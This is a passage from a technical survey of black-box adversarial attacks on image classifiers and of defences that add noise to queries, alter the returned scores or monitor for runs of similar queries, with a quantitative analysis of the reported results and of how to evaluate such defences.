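Retraining the surrogates during the attack helped on MNIST. The share of examples that transferred to the defended network rose from 3.4% to 5.1%, AutoZOOM's success rate from 7.5% to 8.6%, and NES's from 5.5% to 7.3%. The surrogates also became harder to fool. In one case, the share of images on which a white-box attack fooled all of them at once fell from 97% to 25%. The retraining had, in effect, partly defended them. Retraining made almost no difference against the defended CIFAR-10 network.

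An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained can't rely on a mix of ordinary and defended surrogates. Suya and colleagues tried all 31 combinations of three ordinary and two defended CIFAR-10 models, and none transferred well to both kinds of target. With all five, 63.5% of examples transferred to the ordinary target and 9.5% to the defended one. The researchers suggest that the white-box attack concentrates on the ordinary surrogates because fooling them is the easiest way to lower the summed loss. An attacker does better to try the ordinary and defended sets separately on the first few images and keep the set whose examples transfer more often.

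BASES could in principle use its queries to move weight from ordinary surrogates to defended ones. It would start from equal weights, so it might need many updates. Djilani and colleagues did not report testing this.

Suya and colleagues ran AutoZOOM without its distortion term, so their results can't show whether a separate distortion term would help against a defended model.

### An attack without a pixel limit

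The diffusion attack of Chen and colleagues seems at first to contradict these results. They attacked four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, three based on Inception-v3 and one on Inception-ResNet-v2. The table compares the accuracy of these classifiers under attack with the results for eleven ordinary classifiers.

| Attack | Queries per image, at most | Accuracy, defended | Accuracy, ordinary | FID, defended |
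|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 83.2% | 89.4% | 57.8 |
| APA-GC, the strongest transfer attack | 0 | 16.5% | 17.7% | 72.0 |
| Diffusion attack, Q = 60 | 360 | 15.5% | 21.3% | 59.2 |
| Diffusion attack, Q = 120 | 720 | 9.6% | 12.1% | 59.2 |
| Q = 120, with the wrong class in the prompt | 725 | 5.5% | 6.1% | 67.8 |

The defended models had lower accuracy than the ordinary ones under every attack, but this doesn't mean that adversarial training made them weaker, because the two groups contain different architectures. The ordinary group includes vision transformers, which resisted the diffusion attack better than most of the older networks. Adversarial training seems to have helped Inception-v3 a little. With Q = 120 and the wrong class in the prompt, the ordinary version kept only 2.1% accuracy, while the three defended versions kept 4.0% to 6.2%.

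The defence probably helped so little because the diffusion attack has no limit on how much it can change each pixel. On the ordinary classifiers, its typical change of about 0.07 per pixel value was more than four times the largest change that RobustBlack allowed. Adversarial training prepares a model for much smaller changes than these. The defended models were also older, and their training used examples from one-step attacks, while standard adversarial training now uses stronger attacks with several steps.

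The diffusion results therefore can't be ranked beside those for Square, BASES or TREMBA. The measures also differ, since images that the model got wrong before the attack lower the remaining accuracy, while an attack success rate is meant to count only what the attack changed. To compare the diffusion attack with the others, a tester would have to reject every image with a change above 4/255, which would probably leave very few.

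## Results against defences that disturb or monitor queries

Some defences leave the model unchanged but interfere with the attacker's queries, either by returning altered scores or by cutting off users whose queries look like an attack. These defences can corrupt or limit what the attacker learns about the queried loss f, but they can't affect the calculation of the distortion D, because the attacker still knows δ exactly. The formulas for the distortion step and the clipping therefore remain correct.

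Inaccurate information about f can still affect the distortion step indirectly, because the starting point of ADMM's z-update depends on the latest gradient estimate. If that estimate is wrong, the formula solves the step exactly, but from the wrong starting point.

### How noisy scores spoil a gradient estimate

Suppose a defence adds random noise to the scores, so that the loss difference along direction v_j is off by an amount n_j. The random gradient estimate multiplies each difference by d/(νQ) and by v_j, so the noise adds

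(d/(νQ)) Σ_j n_j v_j

to the estimate. Let the n_j be independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation s. When we square the length of this sum, the products of different terms average to 0. Each v_j has length 1, so each of the Q remaining terms averages s². This gives

added expected squared error = (d/(νQ))² × Qs² = d²s²/(ν²Q).

With d = 784, s = 0.01, ν = 0.5 and Q = 20, the added error is about 12.3. The noise therefore adds a vector of typical length 3.5, even though each loss difference is off by only about 0.01.

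The noise terms are not quite independent in practice, because all Q differences subtract the same noisy value at δ. The formula still holds, since the random directions are independent of one another.

This error comes on top of the 39‖g‖² that the estimate has on MNIST without any noise. If the true gradient has length 4, the noise-free error is about 630, so noise of 0.01 adds only 2%. Noise of about 0.07 would double the error. Noise does more harm where the loss is nearly flat, because it doesn't shrink with the gradient. Estimating the gradient of f + γD as a whole would not help, since the same noise enters the sum.

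An attacker can reduce the added error by probing farther. Doubling ν divides this error by four without extra queries, but the estimate then averages the slope over a wider region, where the loss may curve. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) report in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that the failure rate of NES on ImageNet rose from 5.1% to 22.8% when they raised the typical change per pixel value in each probe from 0.01 to 0.05.

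Using more directions also helps. Doubling Q halves both the added error and the estimate's own error, but each step then takes 41 queries instead of 21. The attacker could instead repeat each query and average the answers, but this reduces only the noise. With 210 queries, averaging ten answers for each of 20 directions leaves an error of 39‖g‖² + 1.2, while querying 209 directions once each leaves 3.7‖g‖² + 1.2.

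In tests by Qin and colleagues with a fixed limit of 10,000 queries on ImageNet, averaging ten answers slightly raised the failure rate of NES, from 76.2% to 78.1%, but halved that of the Square Attack, from 35.3% to 17.1%. This may be because NES already averages over many directions, whereas the Square Attack accepts or rejects each change on a single comparison.

### Noise added to the image

The defence that Qin and colleagues tested adds Gaussian noise to the image before the model classifies it. Let σ be the standard deviation of this noise for each pixel value. If the loss is a straight slope, each answer is off by about σ‖g‖, so s = √2 σ‖g‖. A probe of length ν changes a typical pixel value by μ = ν/√d. Substituting both into the formula gives an added error of

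2d(σ/μ)²‖g‖²/Q,

which is about 2(σ/μ)² times the estimate's own error. Qin and colleagues also conclude that the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's probe determines how well the defence works.

By this formula, with σ = 0.02, ZO-ADMM's published settings would make the total squared error about 11 times as large on CIFAR-10 and 860 times as large on ImageNet, where ν = 0.5 changes a typical pixel value by only 0.001. These figures are rough because the loss is probably not linear over such distances. Shrinking ν normally makes an estimate more accurate, but here it amplifies the noise. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) likewise found that the estimate does not converge to the true gradient.

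Noise in the image can also change the label. With σ = 0.02, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on unaltered ImageNet pictures fell from 74.9% to 73.0%.

### Three defences that alter only the scores

Three defences avoid this loss of accuracy by changing the scores after classification while keeping the top label. They appear in *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026), *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026).

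| | Dashed Line Defense (February) | Random Logit Scaling (July) | Gradient confusion (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Square | NES, Bandits, Square, SignHunter, ZO-signSGD, BruSLe | Bandits, Square, SignHunter, BruSLe |
| Queries per image, at most | 2,500 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Attacker who knows of the defence | three modified search tactics | averaging of repeated answers | two tactics made for other defences |
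| Label-only attacks | none | none | none |
| Surrogate-based attacks | none | none | none |
| Accuracy lost | none | none | none |
| Effect on confidence | calibration not measured | calibration error rises from 0.027 to 0.040 | probabilities change by 0.58 in total, on average |

All the attacks were untargeted, and the main tests used an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. Success rates cannot be compared across the three studies because their query limits differ tenfold.

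### Dashed Line Defense

Dashed Line Defense reports a false gap between the correct class's score and that of its nearest rival. It divides the possible gaps into intervals of length 6 and cuts each interval into narrow strips. As the true gap falls, the reported gap falls in every other strip and rises in the strips between.

The table applies the published settings to three images, treating the scores as logits. The confidence figures ignore all but the top two classes.

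| True gap | Reported gap | True confidence | Reported confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 3.83 | 95% | 98% |
| 2.8 | 0.96 | 94% | 72% |
| 2.3 | 1.11 | 91% | 75% |

An attacker who moves from the first image to the second sees a large improvement and accepts it. Moving to the third would be real progress, but it looks like a setback, so the attacker rejects it and gets stuck. Repeating the query doesn't help, because the same image always gets the same answer. The example also shows that honest users can get misleading confidence scores, since two almost equally certain predictions can come back as 98% and 72%.

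On 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, Fu and colleagues tested the ordinary Square Attack and three versions for an attacker who expects a defence. One version reverses direction when progress stalls. The other two sometimes accept a change that looks worse, either with a fixed probability or with one that falls over time (simulated annealing). Simulated annealing did best against the new defence. The table shows the accuracy that remained.

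| Network | Ordinary attack, no defence | Ordinary attack, defence | Annealing, no defence | Annealing, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 1.6% | 72.3% | 58.1% | 60.9% |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1% | 76.4% | 61.5% | 66.3% |
| MaxViT-T | 15.1% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 81.4% |

Annealing, the attack in the last column, is weak even without a defence. It leaves the undefended WideResNet with 58.1% accuracy, while the ordinary attack leaves 1.6%. The defence adds only 3 to 5 points against annealing, so most of the remaining 60.9% reflects the weakness of the attack. Fu and colleagues present this column as the defence's worst case, but a better adaptive attack could push accuracy much lower.

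The linear version of AAA, an earlier defence of the same kind, kept 73.4% accuracy on the WideResNet against the ordinary attack, but only 22.2% when the attacker reversed direction after stalling.

Fu and colleagues also prove that an ordinary attack almost never succeeds against a randomised version of their defence, even with unlimited queries. If no step changes the gap by more than 0.5, their bound on the probability of success is 0.5¹¹, or about 1 in 2,000. In the experiment, the attack still succeeded against that version on 29.8% of the WideResNet images. The proof assumes that the gap starts at 6 or more and changes only in small steps, and one or both assumptions must often fail.

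### Random Logit Scaling

Random Logit Scaling multiplies all the logits by a new random number m for each query. Because m is positive, the ranking of the classes doesn't change. In the narrower of the two main settings, m is drawn uniformly from between 0.5 and 10.

The attack loss built from log probabilities is a difference between two logits, so the defence also multiplies it by m. A query on an image with a true loss of 1.25 can return any value from about 0.6 to 12.5. Dividing by the average m, 5.25, leaves noise in a loss difference of about 0.74 times the loss. By the formula above, the added error on MNIST is about 105,000 at a loss of 1.25 and 670 at a loss of 0.1, so the defence is much stronger far from the decision boundary than close to it.

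Dashtbani and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images on a ResNet-50. The wider setting draws m from 0.5 to 1,000.

| Attack | No defence | m up to 10 | m up to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.3% | 57.8% | 56.9% |
| Bandits | 99.6% | 54.2% | 27.5% |
| Square | 100% | 59.6% | 48.5% |
| SignHunter | 100% | 24.5% | 21.4% |
| ZO-signSGD | 79.2% | 51.8% | 48.5% |

These attacks used the scores as returned. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the attacker knew about the defence and averaged the answers to repeated queries. With m up to 10, the Square Attack succeeded on 40% of images without averaging and 55% when it averaged ten answers (2,000 images each), and on 74% when it averaged a hundred (1,000 images). Dashtbani and colleagues did not test an attack designed around the scaling, so 74% is not an upper limit.

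Their figures for the ordinary Square Attack also vary. It succeeded on 59.9% of 1,000 images in one table and 69.3% of 10,000 images in another, with the same type of CIFAR-10 network and the same settings. Chance alone is unlikely to produce such a large gap.

The defence makes the model's confidence scores less reliable. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On CIFAR-10 it averaged 0.040 in the narrow setting and 0.045 in the wide one, compared with 0.027 without the defence. A user who submits the same picture twice also gets two different confidence scores.

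### Gradient confusion

Gradient confusion alters the returned probabilities without adding randomness. For each query, the defender uses the model's internals to calculate the true gradient of the attack loss. An optimiser then adjusts the probabilities so that the gradient they imply points away from the true one.

Javeri and colleagues tested the defence on 1,000 images per dataset. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it reduced the Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7%, compared with 47.3% under Random Logit Scaling and 43.4% under AAA. On ViT-B/16, an ImageNet vision transformer, it reduced the rate from 97.9% to 33.8%, but AAA reduced it further, to 26.7%.

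Over 100 steps of the Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the false gradient pointed about 25° to 28° away from the true gradient on average. A short step in a direction 28° off still makes 88% of the progress of a step along the true gradient. For a random search with small steps, the chance of a wrong decision is roughly the angle divided by 180°, or about one in six at 28°. The angle alone probably doesn't explain such a large fall in the success rate.

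Javeri and colleagues also argue that the defence provably slows attacks that estimate gradients. They prove that it raises an upper limit on the attacker's error, which weakens the attacker's guarantee but does not prove that the attack gets slower. Fu and colleagues make the same objection to the proofs of Qin and colleagues.

The tests with adaptive attackers are weak. One attacker averaged ten answers to each query, which doesn't help against a defence that always gives the same answer to the same query. The other used a direction-reversing tactic designed for AAA. On ViT-B/16, the two attackers succeeded on 24.0% and 30.1% of images respectively, both less often than the unmodified Square Attack. Nobody has yet reported an attack designed for gradient confusion.

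The defence changed the returned probabilities by a total of 0.58 on ImageNet, compared with 0.33 for Random Logit Scaling. A total of 0.58 means that the defence moved 0.29 of the probability from some classes to others, enough to lower a confidence of 90% to 61%. Javeri and colleagues did not measure calibration error. The extra calculations add about 15% to the time per query.

### Recognising a run of similar queries

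A defender who monitors queries stores recent ones and compares each new query with them, because an attack usually sends many slight variations of one image. If a query is too similar to earlier ones, the defender can reject it or ban the account. *Blacklight* (2020), a well-known example, compares compact fingerprints of the images, and its developers report that it often detects an attack after a few queries.

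Honest users also send similar pictures, such as successive frames from a security camera. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives an upper limit on the detection rate. This limit falls as the defender allows fewer false alarms. In the paper's tests of two monitoring systems, catching more attack queries always meant flagging more harmless ones.

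*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second check to reduce false alarms. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the model's probabilities tend to follow a pattern over time. The system raises an alarm only when the images are similar and the probabilities show this pattern. It flagged all 100 attack sequences on each dataset and none of the 100 sequences of camera stills. With its default settings, Blacklight flagged all 100 camera sequences on CIFAR-10 and 96 on ImageNet.

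Lee and colleagues' system detected nearly all the queries from two score-based and three label-only attacks when they were mixed into a longer stream of queries. The false-alarm rate averaged 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet. A service that received a million harmless queries a day would wrongly flag 60,000 of them at the ImageNet rate. Detection took about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Lee and colleagues did not test ZO-ADMM, but if their system recognised it as quickly, it would detect the attack during the first gradient estimate on CIFAR-10 and the third on ImageNet.

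Monitoring limits queries without changing the model, so an attack that the monitor stops early is weak evidence of how robust the model is. If the owner cooperates, a tester should measure the model's robustness with the monitor off and report the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates separately.

### Checking whether the adversarial examples are gone

A defence can remove nearby adversarial examples, so that the model classifies those images correctly, or it can leave them in place and make them harder to find. Adversarial training removes some of them. The three score-altering defences only make them harder to find. These defences never change a label, so any image that fools the undefended model also fools the defended one.

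The Square Attack found adversarial examples for 98.4% of images on the undefended WideResNet. All of these examples still exist under Dashed Line Defense, but the attack finds them for only 27.7% of images when it has to use the altered scores. Doubling the limit from 5,000 to 10,000 queries raised the success rate by only about 2 points. This shows that the search is stuck, because the same attack succeeded on every image without the defence. Dashtbani and colleagues instead take the small gain as a sign of genuine robustness.

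Label-only attacks such as ADBA-md lose nothing to these defences, because they never use the scores.

To check whether a defence is hiding adversarial examples, an evaluator can run a strong white-box attack on the model without the score-altering step, at the same distortion limit, and send each finished image to the defended service once. If the images still fool the service, the defence has only made them harder to find. If the defence adds noise before or inside the model, the white-box attack has to average over that noise, and the evaluator should submit each image several times.

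Other warning signs need less access. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats it as a strong indication of hidden gradients when black-box attacks succeed and white-box attacks fail. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, add that a larger distortion limit should raise the success rate, and that unlimited distortion should bring it to 100%. In one case, Random Logit Scaling with m up to 1,000 on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, doubling the limit to 0.1 instead lowered the success rate of Bandits from 1.6% to 0.5%. The attack had stopped working, so its low success rate provides almost no evidence about the model.

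Passing such checks doesn't prove that a model is robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a counterexample among defences that inject noise into the network.

When Qin and colleagues added image noise to an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the Square Attack's failure rate on ImageNet rose from 15.9% to 38.6%. The model's weights did not change, so most of the increase probably came from the noise misleading the search. Noise that forces the search to use more queries can still deter an attacker who has to pay for each one.
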